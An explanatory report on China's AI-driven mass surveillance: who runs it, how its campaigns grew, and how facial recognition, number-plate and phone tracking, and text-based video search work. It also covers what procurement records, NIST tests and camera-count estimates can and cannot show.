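# AI-driven mass surveillance in China and its lessons for other states

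## What the Chinese surveillance system consists of and who runs it

Mass surveillance means collecting data on a whole population, not only on suspects. In China, the data includes video from cameras in public places, what people write and share online, payments and other financial records, and registers that link each resident to an identity number, address, phone and travel history. Machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples, does a growing share of the searching, sorting and linking. No single organisation runs the whole system. The police own the largest part, the Communist Party supervises the police, separate regulators oversee the internet and the banks, and private companies build much of the technology.

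### Who controls what

The Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, has led most of the big surveillance programmes. Local forces, the public security bureaus, answer to it through several levels of administration and do much that police in many other countries do not. Shenzhen Public Security Bureau's accounts for 2024, *2024年度深圳市公安局部门决算*, list household registration, identity cards and residence permits among its duties, alongside criminal investigation, the policing of public computer networks and the supervision of public-security video. The bureau therefore both searches for people and keeps the register of who lives in the city. Shanghai Public Security Bureau's accounts for 2025, *上海市公安局（本级）2025年度决算*, list the duty to keep track of conditions affecting stability before the duty to prevent and investigate crime.

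*The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, published by the Asia Society's online magazine ChinaFile, describes how the party oversees the ministry. The ministry reports to the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, a party body that also oversees prosecutors and courts, and local commissions supervise local police in the same way. In 2018 the party dissolved two other central bodies and gave their work to the central commission. One of them had handled "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for preventing and suppressing unrest, since 1998. Some party offices also buy and run their own cameras.

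Online speech has a different regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both a state agency and the office of a party commission. It sets the rules on what internet companies must remove, and the companies do most of the removing. It also shares authority over the technical standards committee that turns political requirements into tests for AI developers, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Many other agencies monitor the internet too. For ChinaFile's *Message Control*, researchers read some 3,100 tenders from 2007 to 2020 for "public-opinion monitoring", the official and commercial term for tracking online discussion, warning of sensitive topics and guiding the response. The buyers came from across the party and the state, and they wanted software that would help human censors rather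 than replace them.

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, supervises banks and payment companies, collects their reports of suspicious transactions and issues the digital yuan, or e-CNY. It is a financial regulator, not a surveillance agency, though it has access to very revealing data. That access does not establish how much of the data reaches the police.

### Two decades of campaigns

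The system grew through national campaigns, which reached different places at different times and often overlapped.

| Programme | Start | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Shield | Planned from 1998; first phase built 2003–2006 | Move police records into databases and connect police forces over a common network |
| Safe Cities | 2003 | Video surveillance for city management and public order |
| Skynet | 2005 | Round-the-clock video of major districts, streets, schools and business centres |
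| Smart Cities | 2012 | Use sensors and city data for services and for policing |
| Sharp Eyes | 2015 | Cover and connect all "key public spaces", rural ones included, by the end of 2020 |
| Police clouds | Under way by 2017 | Pool data about individuals at provincial level |

Golden Shield was mostly an office-automation project for the police, and it gave them searchable population records before most of the cameras existed. People often confuse it with the Great Firewall, the filter that blocks foreign websites.

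Sharp Eyes takes its name from a Mao-era saying about the watchful eyes of the masses. Nine party and state bodies issued the policy behind it, whereas the police ministry alone had overseen the earlier video campaigns. Officials openly justified the program on political grounds as well as crime-fighting ones. Official documents from different places used identical wording to warn that easier travel and communication let people "cross jurisdictions to band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". Despite the change in slogans, ChinaFile found no great difference between what local offices bought under Skynet and what they bought under Sharp Eyes.

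### The number that joins the records

Every Chinese citizen has an 18-digit identity number for life. Six digits give the place of first registration, eight give the date of birth, three are a serial number, and the last is a check digit that catches typing errors. The number lets computers match a person's records exactly. Matching by name would cause constant mistakes, because a few hundred thousand people share the name Zhang Wei alone.

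Real-name registration puts that number, or something traceable to it, into otherwise separate records. Banks have had to check customers' identities since 2000. Train ticket buyers have had to identify themselves on all lines since 2012, and phone companies have had to register every new subscriber since 2013. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires internet companies to verify users' identities before letting them post or send messages, which they usually do through a registered phone number. Hotels record guests' identity cards. In July 2025 the government added a voluntary online identity credential, which lets people prove who they are to a website without giving it the number, though the state still knows who holds each credential.

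A police officer who types in one identity number can see the person's train journeys from railway records, their hotel stays from hotel records, and their phone number from phone company records. The phone number can then be used to find their social media accounts. The officer can also search for everyone who took the same train and stayed at the same hotel, and get a list of possible associates, none of whom was under suspicion beforehand.

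In a 2017 tender described by ChinaFile, police in the Xiangfang district of Harbin, in north-east China, asked for a system very close to this. One module would analyse phone information, rail tickets and hotel stays of "key persons", the police category for people kept under special attention, such as dissidents, drug users, former prisoners and petitioners (people who take complaints to higher authorities). A second would reconstruct financial relationships from bank card transactions. Another would link people who had used the same hotel, internet café or flight. Police in several provinces also sought "WiFi sniffers", street devices that pick up identifying codes from passing phones and can supply data for the same kind of search. These codes are of little use until they are matched to subscribers in a register.

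The join has two obvious weak points. A phone registered to a cousin identifies the cousin rather than the person using it. The join also works only if the same search can reach all the records, directly or through a connection, and this has been much harder to achieve than the slogans imply.

### How well the parts connect

The most detailed public evidence on this is ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg. They could not report on the ground in China, so they worked from the government's procurement website, where agencies post what they want to buy. They kept only notices that contained a surveillance-related term and had a buyer whose name matched a type of body charged with monitoring the public. This produced 76,375 notices from 29 June 2004 to 19 May 2020. About 7,000 had supplementary documents, some of them hundreds of pages long. Because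 one purchase can generate several notices, ChinaFile also made a narrower set of 22,061 in which a company had won the contract.

The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, and in 2019 authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment of some type. (Some of that growth may come from agencies posting more of their purchases online. It is a count of notices, not of cameras.)

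The study's main finding, however, was that coordination was "partial at best". More than 8,500 agencies bought through the roughly 22,000 awarded contracts. About 65 percent of these buyers were police bodies and roughly a tenth were party organisations. No single database held all the country's surveillance data, and the police ministry and its branches alone had at least half a dozen systems that did not necessarily connect. A tracking system could lose a target who crossed a county line. Batke and Ohlberg's *Cameras and Software* adds that each place's equipment reflects the money, priorities and technology at the time a campaign arrived, so even neighbouring systems can differ in age and capability.

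Shawan, a county of some 200,000 people in Xinjiang, shows how far surveillance plans can exceed what is already installed. In 2017 it had 484 cameras feeding various separate systems. A feasibility study proposed 4,791, on platforms that would span township, county and prefecture and run over the public internet, a private video network and the police intranet. One platform would collect video from hotels, petrol stations, schools and shops. Beijing is far richer, but in 2019 it was still seeking a platform to combine footage from different departments' cameras.

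In its 2015 policy on video surveillance, the central government likewise complained of inadequate planning and of networking and sharing without common standards. This is good evidence because officials had no reason to invent these problems. Samantha Hoffman, then an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warned ChinaFile against reading this as plain chaos. She pointed to a lot of standardisation, by government and among companies, in projects meant to run for decades. The two views are compatible, because the fragmentation seen in 2020 was a stage in the system's development and is a poor basis for predicting its condition in 2026.

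Later research points towards closer integration, though not conclusively. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that technology has made it possible to integrate data across whole provinces and even the country, and expects the party to set up a national digital command centre soon. This does not establish that data has been integrated on that scale, and the party has yet to set up the centre. Ryan and colleagues document a different change, the spread of newer AI into censorship, policing, courts and prisons between 2023 and 2025. They find that AI now carries out much of the online censorship but still depends on human reviewers for political and cultural judgement.

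China's Ministry of Finance (2026) puts national spending on public security at 1.529 trillion yuan in 2025 (somewhat over $200 billion), about 5 percent of general public spending, and budgets 1.567 trillion for 2026. The category covers police, courts, prosecutors and prisons, and the published total has no separate line for surveillance. Central government spent only 244 billion yuan of the 2025 total. Local governments spent the other 84 percent, which helps explain why there are so many buyers and incompatible systems. ChinaFile could trace just over 14 billion yuan of contracts mentioning Sharp Eyes between 2016 and 2020, less than 1 percent of one year's public security spending today. That is certainly an undercount of surveillance spending, and in some localities such purchases equalled half of a year's public security expenses.

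### What the software does, in plain words

A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into categories, such as posts about a strike and all other posts. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled. It usually produces a score instead of a yes or no, so someone must choose a *threshold*, the score above which the software reports a match or raises an alert. Choosing it is a policy decision as much as a technical one. In 2019, the party's political-legal commission in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district bought a system that allowed up to 999 watchlists (sets of people to look for), each with its own alarm threshold.

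A neural network is a program made of many simple calculating units, with connections adjusted during training. It can compute an *embedding* from an image or a text, which is a list of numbers designed so that similar items get similar numbers. Two photographs of the same person should produce lists that are close together. Facial recognition consists largely of computing this list for a new face and measuring its distance from the stored lists. The same method can find posts that express similar meanings in different words.

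A *false positive* is an alert about a person or item that the software should not have flagged. How much these matter depends on the *base rate*, the share of the population that really has the feature in question. Take an invented case. Cameras check 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are on a watchlist. The software catches 99 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It then raises 990 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only 9 percent of alerts are right. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of correct alerts is

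*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Raising the threshold reduces both false alerts and correct detections. If false positives fall to 0.01 percent and detection to 90 percent, nearly half the alerts are right, but the system misses 100 wanted people. For rare things, such as a planned bombing, a far smaller share of alerts would be right. A vendor's claim of "99 percent accuracy" is therefore of little use to a buyer on its own.

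A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network, trained on huge amounts of text, that can read, classify, summarise and write. Older classifiers need labelled examples for each category, but an LLM can often work from an instruction in ordinary language, so a censor or police analyst can ask about a new topic the day it appears. The LLM can also draft the report afterwards. LLMs make errors too, so the base-rate arithmetic also applies to their alerts.

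### What the evidence can prove

Tenders prove that an office wanted something and award notices prove that a company won the contract, but neither proves that anyone installed the equipment or that it works. Even the stated requirements should be read with some care, because the intermediary companies that handle the bidding prepare the long annexes. The record is also incomplete. ChinaFile found only 176 notices from Xinjiang, where surveillance was expanding fastest, and suspects that officials deleted others after press coverage. Official accounts have gaps too. The Xinjiang Public Security Department's 2025 accounts, *新疆维吾尔自治区公安厅2025年度部门决算公开说明*, report an income of about 1.58 billion yuan but list the department's functions and structure as non-public.

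Leaked files come closest to showing a system in operation because they can contain real instructions and names. The China Cables, internal documents that journalists published in 2019, included bulletins about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police data system used in Xinjiang. But a leak covers particular offices at particular dates, and outsiders rarely know what is missing from it. Reverse-engineering, which means taking a program apart to see how it works, gives more detail. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's phone app and established which facts it prompted officers to record. Examining an app cannot show everything that happens on the police servers, or how carefully officers fill in the forms.

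Researchers can directly test products that are open to the public. Ryan and colleagues gave Chinese AI models 200 politically sensitive images to see what the models would refuse or distort. They also read more than 100 job advertisements for censors, which show what work companies still pay people to do. State media are useful for learning what officials aim to do and that the government wants credit for a system, but they seldom report how many searches failed for each success they celebrate.

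Interviews are the best source on what surveillance feels like and how people change their behaviour, but they are weak evidence of how the surveillance works. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies Xinjiang, told ChinaFile that rumours there make people think the technology is better than it is. Even people the police catch may not know how they were found. The civil rights advocate Xu Zhiyong hid for nearly two months before his detention in February 2020. He had given up his mobile phone but sometimes went out to exercise and eat. It is still unclear whether a camera recognised him, and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch compared searching for definitive proof in such cases to looking for "a needle in the sea".

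## How cameras identify people and vehicles

Facial recognition on a street depends heavily on where the camera is mounted, because the software needs a fairly sharp and fairly frontal picture. Later processing cannot recover detail that the camera did not capture. When Xiqiao, a town of roughly 300,000 people in Guangdong province, planned 300 facial recognition cameras in 2019, officials ranked the possible sites by how people move through them. Security checkpoints came first, according to ChinaFile, because people queue there and pass the camera one at a time. Schools, hospitals and shopping malls, where people walk in groups, came second, and pavements and scenic areas came last.

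Marketing tends to skip this problem. In a promotional video by Dahua, one of China's largest camera makers, software builds a clean model of a man's face as he speeds past in a car, at night, in a baseball cap. It then recognises him from a camera more than 30 feet up. IPVM, in *Dahua is irresponsibly marketing for safe city projects*, called this "serious science fiction". (IPVM is a website that tests surveillance equipment.)

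Dedicated facial recognition cameras were still a minority in 2019. Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras that year and listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple that draws tourists. But the software can use images from any camera with sharp enough pictures, so police may have been able to use it with some of the others too.

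### From lens to alert

When a woman walks past a camera at a bus station, a detection program looks for faces in each frame and draws a box around hers. It follows the box from frame to frame and keeps the best picture, so a blink or a turned head does little harm. Another program then finds landmarks, usually the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. This step, called alignment, removes differences caused by the camera's angle and distance. A neural network then turns the aligned picture into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called an embedding.

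The software compares this list with each list in a *gallery*, the stored set of known faces. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the list *a* treated as an arrow, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

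A high score means only that two items are alike in the ways the network learned to register. It is not a probability, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance that two pictures show the same person. Ryan and colleagues encountered this limit when they used the same measure to compare texts, expressing it as a distance (one minus the similarity). Two answers from a Chinese chatbot about deaths in the Great Leap Forward were only 0.08 apart, yet one stressed government policy and the other stressed famine and medical shortages.

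If the best score passes the threshold, the system raises an alert, which typically shows the new image beside the stored one, with a time and place. Police in Luchuan county, Guangxi, wanted up to five watchlists, each with a different type of alarm, and software that could spot wigs and fake moustaches. Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition across their camera network in November 2026. The police say that officers review whatever the system flags and that it keeps personal data for six months at most (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

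The camera itself can make the comparison if the gallery is small, but larger galleries need a server. The trade magazine asmag reviewed a Dahua camera that holds up to 10,000 face images in five libraries and also estimates age, gender and facial expression. According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, China's older network sent footage to central data centres and focused on finding specific individuals, whereas newer systems can also search video from a written description.

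### Checking one person and searching for many

A one-to-one check tests whether two pictures show the same person. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it by face, and so does a gate that compares a traveller with the photograph on an identity card. In both cases, the software checks an identity that the person has claimed. A one-to-many search starts without a claimed identity and compares the face with everyone in the gallery of stored faces.

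Searching for a face in a gallery is much harder than checking it against one photo, because every additional comparison is another chance of a false match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of facial recognition. In one-to-one results reported by the American vendor ROC (2025), the threshold allows one false match per million comparisons between different people. At that threshold, searching a watchlist of 10,000 people would produce, on average, one false match for every 100 passers-by who aren't on it. With a gallery of 12 million, each face would produce about 12 false matches. One-to-many searches therefore need far stricter thresholds, which miss more of the people police are looking for.

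Identifying people is easier at checkpoints in Xinjiang because they present an ID card. Byler's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (ChinaFile, 2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student and former detainee, scanned her card at a shopping mall in the summer of 2019 and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded at once because she had left the area where police allowed her to be. On such trips she would pretend that she had forgotten her card, which suggests that the system relied more on the card than on her face.

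Police can also run a one-to-many search on recordings. They may then drop the threshold and have an officer look through the closest faces, say the top 50. NIST (2021) measures misses for both uses, and its miss rate depends on the size of the gallery, the threshold and the number of candidates examined. A search without a threshold always returns candidates, even when the right person is not in the gallery.

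Some software sorts faces by ethnicity without identifying anyone. Healy (2021), in expert testimony to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, described systems trained to detect whether a person in an image is Uyghur. ChinaFile found requests for this function in tenders from Guangxi and Beijing, far from Xinjiang. Such a system needs no watchlist because it can raise an alert about any member of the group, so even its correct results can flag people whom nobody suspects of anything.

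### How many alerts are right

Suppose one million faces pass a city's cameras in a day and 100 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The table shows the share of correct alerts in this case and two variations, calculated with the formula given earlier.

| Assumption | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90 percent; one false positive per 10,000 faces | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
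| Catches 90 percent; one false positive per 1,000 faces | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Poor images: catches 60 percent; one per 10,000 | 60 | about 100 | 38% |
| Only 10 listed people pass; catches 90 percent; one per 10,000 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

The seriousness of a hundred false alerts a day depends on how police respond to them. An officer who glances at the two photographs and dismisses each bad match has a modest amount of extra work, but if each alert sends a patrol to stop someone, police stop a hundred wrong people a day.

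Someone who closely resembles a person on a watchlist may cause false alerts week after week, while most people will never cause one. If errors were random, at one false positive per 10,000 scans, a commuter who passes a camera twice a day would have about a 7 percent chance of at least one false alert in a year.

### What NIST's tests show

Companies submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on large sets of images. Its biggest one-to-many test uses a gallery of 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned vendor, reports that it came first in most scenarios of the latest round and that its errors in searches of border photographs fell by more than 40 percent in a year. This relative figure could mean a fall from 1 percent to 0.6 percent or from 0.1 percent to 0.06 percent. NIST found in 2018 that the best software failed in about 0.2 percent of searches with good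 portraits, down from 4 percent in 2014. Facial recognition with good pictures is now very accurate, and arguments that it basically doesn't work are out of date.

Face recognition software makes more errors on poor images. In 2021 NIST removed some unsuitable images from its police-photograph tests, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject, and the miss rate fell for every algorithm. Street cameras capture many profile views, and nobody removes them. In NIST's 2017 Face in Video Evaluation, the best software recognised about 94 percent of travellers at an airport boarding gate, but only 36 to 87 percent of people walking through a sports venue, depending on where the camera was. Current software would surely do better in both places, but the gap probably remains because it comes from angle, light, distance and crowding.

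Accuracy also differs between demographic groups. In a 2019 study, NIST found that many one-to-one algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. Several algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, so training data is a likely cause. In one-to-many searches of American police photographs, Black women had the highest rate of false positives, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups. IDEMIA says it is now in the top tier for fairness on this measure, but ranking well against competitors does not show that its error rates are equal across groups.

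If Chinese developers train their systems mostly on Han Chinese faces, the systems may misidentify Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities more often. This is a guess that no public test has confirmed or ruled out. British police publish error data from live operations, but there is no known Chinese equivalent, so NIST's figures are best read as an upper limit on the accuracy of Chinese street systems.

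### The seven-minute test in Guiyang

The best-known demonstration of Chinese facial recognition dates from December 2017, when police in Guiyang, a south-western city of about 3.5 million people, let the BBC correspondent John Sudworth try to avoid their cameras. Officers first took his photograph at the police centre, Sun reported for Chinese state television in *China's Skynet Project 'catches' BBC correspondent in minutes*. He then set off for the railway station and passed three cameras on a footbridge. Police met him at the station seven minutes after he started, according to China Daily's *China's Skynet Project finds people in minutes* (2017).

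The test shows that a live watchlist search could work in one city in 2017, from photograph to arrest team, but it is poor evidence for much else. Police had a recent photograph taken with the target's cooperation, knew the test was under way, and had strong reason to want it to succeed before a foreign audience. IBTimes UK's *Caught in 7 minutes flat* reasonably described it as "more of a stunt". One success is also weak evidence of the catch rate, since a system that finds only half of its targets would pass a single trial half the time, and a trial with one target cannot measure false alerts. The footage circulated again as if new in December 2026, when it was nine years old and could overstate or understate what current technology can do.

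Guiyang said it had cameras in more than 10,000 public areas and software that could show whom a person met regularly and where they had been in the past week, according to Pulse Nigeria's *One Chinese city is using facial-recognition that can help police*. The BBC test did not check either claim.

### Number plates

Number plates are easier for software to recognise than faces because they are designed to be read. The software finds the plate, corrects for the angle, reads the characters and looks for an exact match in a list. The main difficulty is that criminals use stickers to change a digit or two, so police in Shishan, another town in Guangdong, wanted a system that would notice suspiciously similar numbers.

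Cameras can also check a plate by recognising the car. If the register lists the plate as belonging to a white Volkswagen and the camera sees a black Toyota, the plate is probably fake. A notice from Liaoning province, described by Batke and Ohlberg, called for equipment that could distinguish over a hundred makes of car and thousands of models, with 97 percent accuracy by day and 93 percent at night. Even equipment that met this standard would face the base-rate problem. If 3 percent of identifications were wrong and each caused a mismatch, checking 100,000 cars in daylight would produce 3,000 false warnings, probably far more than the number of fake plates among those cars.

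Camera placement also matters for tracking plates. Shawan county in Xinjiang planned highway checkpoints every 3 kilometres in its main urban areas, every 5 in other urban areas and every 15 elsewhere. Two readings of the same plate at different checkpoints give the car's direction and average speed, and more readings give its route. Dozens of notices also specified an alert when a car entered an area for the first time. One district of Jinan, in Shandong province, wanted the system to text these alerts to police officers. Almost all of these drivers would be visitors with ordinary business there, so the alert mostly identifies outsiders.

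### Bodies, gait and phones

When a face is hidden or too small, software can compare whole bodies. A neural network computes an embedding from a person's clothing, build and anything they carry, and the system looks for similar figures on nearby cameras a little later. This works for following someone across a station, but it fails if they change coats and is less reliable in a crowd of children in the same school uniform. The system also can't name the person until a camera captures a usable image of their face or they show a card.

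Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, usually from a sequence of outlines. In principle it works from behind and at a distance. Sharma (2023), in *Big Brother is watching*, wrote that police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using it to identify people from up to 50 metres away with their faces covered, but gave no source. The claim closely matches what the Chinese company Watrix told the Associated Press in 2018 about its own product. A vendor's account is weak evidence of routine police use. Shoes, bags, injuries and crowds change how people walk or how much of the walk a camera can see.

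Police can also use phones to help identify people. Many police forces sought WiFi sniffers, which can record a phone's MAC address, a hardware code that the phone sends out when it looks for networks. Other devices are designed to collect the IMEI, which identifies the handset, or the IMSI, which identifies the subscriber's SIM card. IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* describes a tender from Qiemo county, in Xinjiang, that included mobile sniffers and under which two companies were to build the system and then run it for nine years.

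A camera next to a sniffer lets software link a face to a phone without any register. Suppose that 500 phones are in range when a man passes the first camera. Perhaps 20 of them are also in range when he passes a second camera across town, and only one when he passes a third the next morning. That phone very likely belongs to him or to someone who travels with him. Newer phones make this harder by sending out temporary, random MAC addresses. Authorities in Fujian, Guangxi and Guangdong hoped sniffers would also reveal the owner's "virtual identities", which the Fujian notice defined as accounts on services such as WeChat and Taobao. In 2020, ChinaFile judged this feasible for some phones because many Chinese apps used weak encryption or none.

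### Joining the sightings

Each sighting becomes a database row containing a time, a place, an image and either an identity or an embedding. The software makes a movement record by collecting the rows that seem to belong to one person and sorting them by time. In some systems that Batke and Ohlberg describe, an officer would pick several images of the same person from a "snapshot library" and the software would draw the route on a map. Beipiao, a city in Liaoning, wanted cameras that connected faces with bodies, plates and vehicles, so that a route could continue when someone got into a car.

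Xiqiao's plan shows how dense such a record might be. A tourist walking up the town's mountain could pass ten cameras, including ones at the bus station, a public toilet and the statue at the top. But errors accumulate along the route. If each of ten links is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole route is right only about 60 percent of the time. One wrong link can put a person in a place they never visited, and it looks the same on a map as the correct links.

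Police can also use a record like this to set up alerts about a person's later movements. According to Chinascope, which summarises an investigation by the blog NetAskari, police tag some foreign correspondents and receive a warning when one of them enters an area. The same system reportedly uses footage to map who spends time with whom.

### How many cameras China has

There is no official national total. Two numbers circulate widely, 600 million and 700 million, and neither comes from anyone counting cameras.

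The figure of 600 million cameras almost certainly began as a forecast. In 2017 the market research firm IHS Markit estimated that China had 176 million cameras in 2016 and would have 626 million by 2020 (Hersey, 2017, *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years*). SCMP's *China the most surveilled nation?* rounded the forecast to 600 million. By 2025 Ryan and colleagues were citing a report that attributed 600 million cameras to the police video programme Skynet alone.

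IHS Markit's forecast covered far more than police cameras. The firm works from shipments and counts professionally installed cameras in shops and offices as well as on streets, according to its *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report 2019* (2019). On that measure, the United States had one camera for every 4.6 people in 2018 and China had one for every 4.1, Security Sales & Integration reported in *U.S. Security Camera Penetration Rate Rivals China's, Report Says* (2019). The total is a poor measure of state surveillance, because the two rates are similar and almost nobody would say that American police watch the streets nearly as closely as Chinese police do.

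The firm's later figures also undercut its forecast of 626 million cameras in China by 2020. TelecomTV's *The US has a security camera penetration rate rivalling China's* gives 210 million for 2015 and 349 million for 2018. The revised number for 2015 is higher than the old one for 2016, so the method or the data must have changed. To reach 626 million by 2020, China would have had to add 277 million cameras in two years, about twice as many as in the previous three. IHS Markit estimated that China had 54 percent of the world's cameras in 2019 and expected just over a billion worldwide in 2021, which implies about 540 million in China that year if its share stayed the same.

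The 700 million figure has even less behind it. Sharma used it in March 2023 without a source, in an article that also quoted an IHS Markit figure of 567 million for 2021. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities* starts from IHS Markit's billion, places 700 million of them in China and assigns every one to Skynet. It then multiplies the resulting national average by each city's population, which gives Shanghai 15,065,778 cameras. The same city totals later spread on social media as data, as Chinascope's *China's Surveillance State* shows. They contain no local information whatsoever. (For Shenzhen the method gives 6.7 million cameras, while Comparitech also cites a report of 1.34 million in 2017 with 16.68 million planned.)

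The official figure for Skynet is much lower. In 2017 a magazine of the *People's Daily* put it at 20 million cameras. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) describes them as a network for detecting and recognising vehicles and pedestrians. The American broadcaster NPR gave China's own estimate as 200 million (Feng, 2019), presumably a count of something different. The research firm IDC forecast 2.76 billion by 2022, or nearly two for every resident (Song, *IDC predicts China to have 2.76 billion surveillance cameras by 2022*). China plausibly had somewhat over half a billion cameras of all kinds in 2021, but how many of them the police can use is unknown.

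Local figures are more useful because it is clear whose cameras they include. Officials in Shishan defined full coverage of key public spaces as 100 cameras per square kilometre and aimed for 30 in one notice. Chicago, which has an unusually large network for an American city, had about 50 government cameras per square kilometre in 2018.

The police video platform in Changning, a district of Shanghai, can currently connect only cameras that the police installed themselves, according to a 2026 tender, Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *上海市公安局长宁分局新一代视频联网设备配套升级改造项目招标需求文件*. The platform can manage a register of a million cameras but relay only 3,000 video streams at once. The planned upgrade would add cameras with other owners and let officers on the police intranet open up to 2,250 streams at once.

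## How software searches video and interprets behaviour

Facial recognition helps police who already know whom they are looking for. It helps little when a witness remembers only a red hat, or when a fight breaks out among people who are not on any watchlist. In those cases the software has to recognise clothing or behaviour rather than identify individuals.

People used to search video and interpret behaviour themselves, and there was always too much to watch. In 2019 Alibaba's system in Harbour City, a Shanghai district with fewer than 100,000 residents, captured more than 20 million images a day, according to Biometric Update's *Shanghai deploys smart city system with biometric facial recognition from Alibaba*. At one second per image, over 230 people would have had to be watching at all times.

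Engineers first made video searchable by training classifiers that each detect one feature, such as whether a person is wearing a hat. Police still buy them. The force in Datong, in northern China, wanted cameras that identify gender, posture and clothing, according to a Financial Times investigation by Olcott (2026), *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*. But with these classifiers, an officer can filter footage only by features that someone chose in advance.

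### Searching video with words

A vision-language model removes that limit because it relates pictures to ordinary text. The best-known design is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. One of its two neural networks computes an embedding from a picture, and the other computes an embedding of the same length from a phrase. OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption would have similar embeddings.

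Each training step takes a batch of *N* pictures with their captions. The program computes the cosine similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between every picture *i* and every caption *j*, and then works out how strongly each picture favours its own caption over the others:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ₁/τ) + … + exp(*s*ᵢₙ/τ))

The number τ, called the temperature, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose a picture scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others, and τ is 0.1. Then *p* is about 67 percent. Training adjusts both networks to push this towards 100 percent, and does the same when each caption is compared with all the pictures. After enough steps, a photograph of a woman in a red hat and the words "a woman wearing a red hat" have similar embeddings, even if the photograph was not in the training data.

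To make video searchable, software samples frames or crops out each person and vehicle it detects, then stores an embedding of each image with the time and the camera's location. When an officer types a description, the text network turns it into an embedding, and the software ranks the stored images by their similarity to it. Hikvision, China's biggest maker of video surveillance equipment, now sells this kind of search. Olcott gives "the woman in the red hat" as an example of a query. Hikvision's previous system could retrieve footage automatically only if police already had a matching image.

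OpenAI reported tests of the general method on standard photograph collections. Its CLIP model ranked the right photograph first for 69 percent of captions in a collection of 1,000, and for 38 percent in one of 5,000. Newer models do better, and an officer can look through the first fifty results instead of relying on the top one. But a city's cameras produce far more than 5,000 pictures, most of them worse than those in the tests. Early models also tended to mix up which words belonged together, so a search for a woman in a red hat might rank a picture of a woman standing next to a man in a red hat highly. If a search doesn't find the woman, that is only weak evidence that she wasn't there.

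No comparable independent test of Hikvision's police products is known. *Guanlan AI Applications* (2026), a Hikvision press release about its large models, promises higher accuracy at lower cost, but this is an advertising claim that still needs independent testing. Even so, failures to find someone matter less here than in live facial recognition, because a person checks the results before anyone acts on them.

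Text search also allows police to target people by what they did, without first having a name or face. For example, an officer could search for everyone who held up a blank sheet of paper, as protesters against Covid lockdowns did in 2022.

### Why the work is moving to the camera

A high-definition camera that sends 4 megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes of video a day. One embedding per second, with 512 numbers of two bytes each, comes to less than 0.1 gigabytes a day. If the camera computes the embeddings itself, it can send roughly 490 times less data and pass on full video only on request. This uses less network capacity and rented computing power. Alerts also arrive sooner because the footage doesn't have to travel to a data centre and queue for analysis.

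Specialised chips make this possible. A person with direct knowledge told Olcott that Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics supplies the chips for Hikvision. New cameras with such chips can cost up to three times as much as older equipment, and a Hikvision salesperson said some local authorities were reluctant to replace everything. These authorities can keep their old cameras and replace the servers between the cameras and the data centre with "AI PCs", which analyse the video close to the cameras. People on the street would not notice the change. But the retrofit cannot improve an old lens, and Chinese summers have damaged many of the cameras that authorities installed in the mid-2010s.

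### The 2026 upgrade

Olcott's investigation is the best evidence of how far this has spread, drawing on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. The push began in 2024, when public security minister Wang Xiaohong told police authorities to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing. Sporadic violent street attacks had become more common, and many attackers were not the kind of people police already watched. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, told Olcott that the old system was "not good at divining and understanding the intentions" of people outside explicit surveillance.

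Hikvision and Huawei have released products that combine computer vision with language models. The products are supposed to raise alerts for erratic driving, growing crowds, unauthorised entry and signs of suicidal behaviour. Industry insiders said the first systems were installed mainly in dense urban areas, including around military sites and government buildings.

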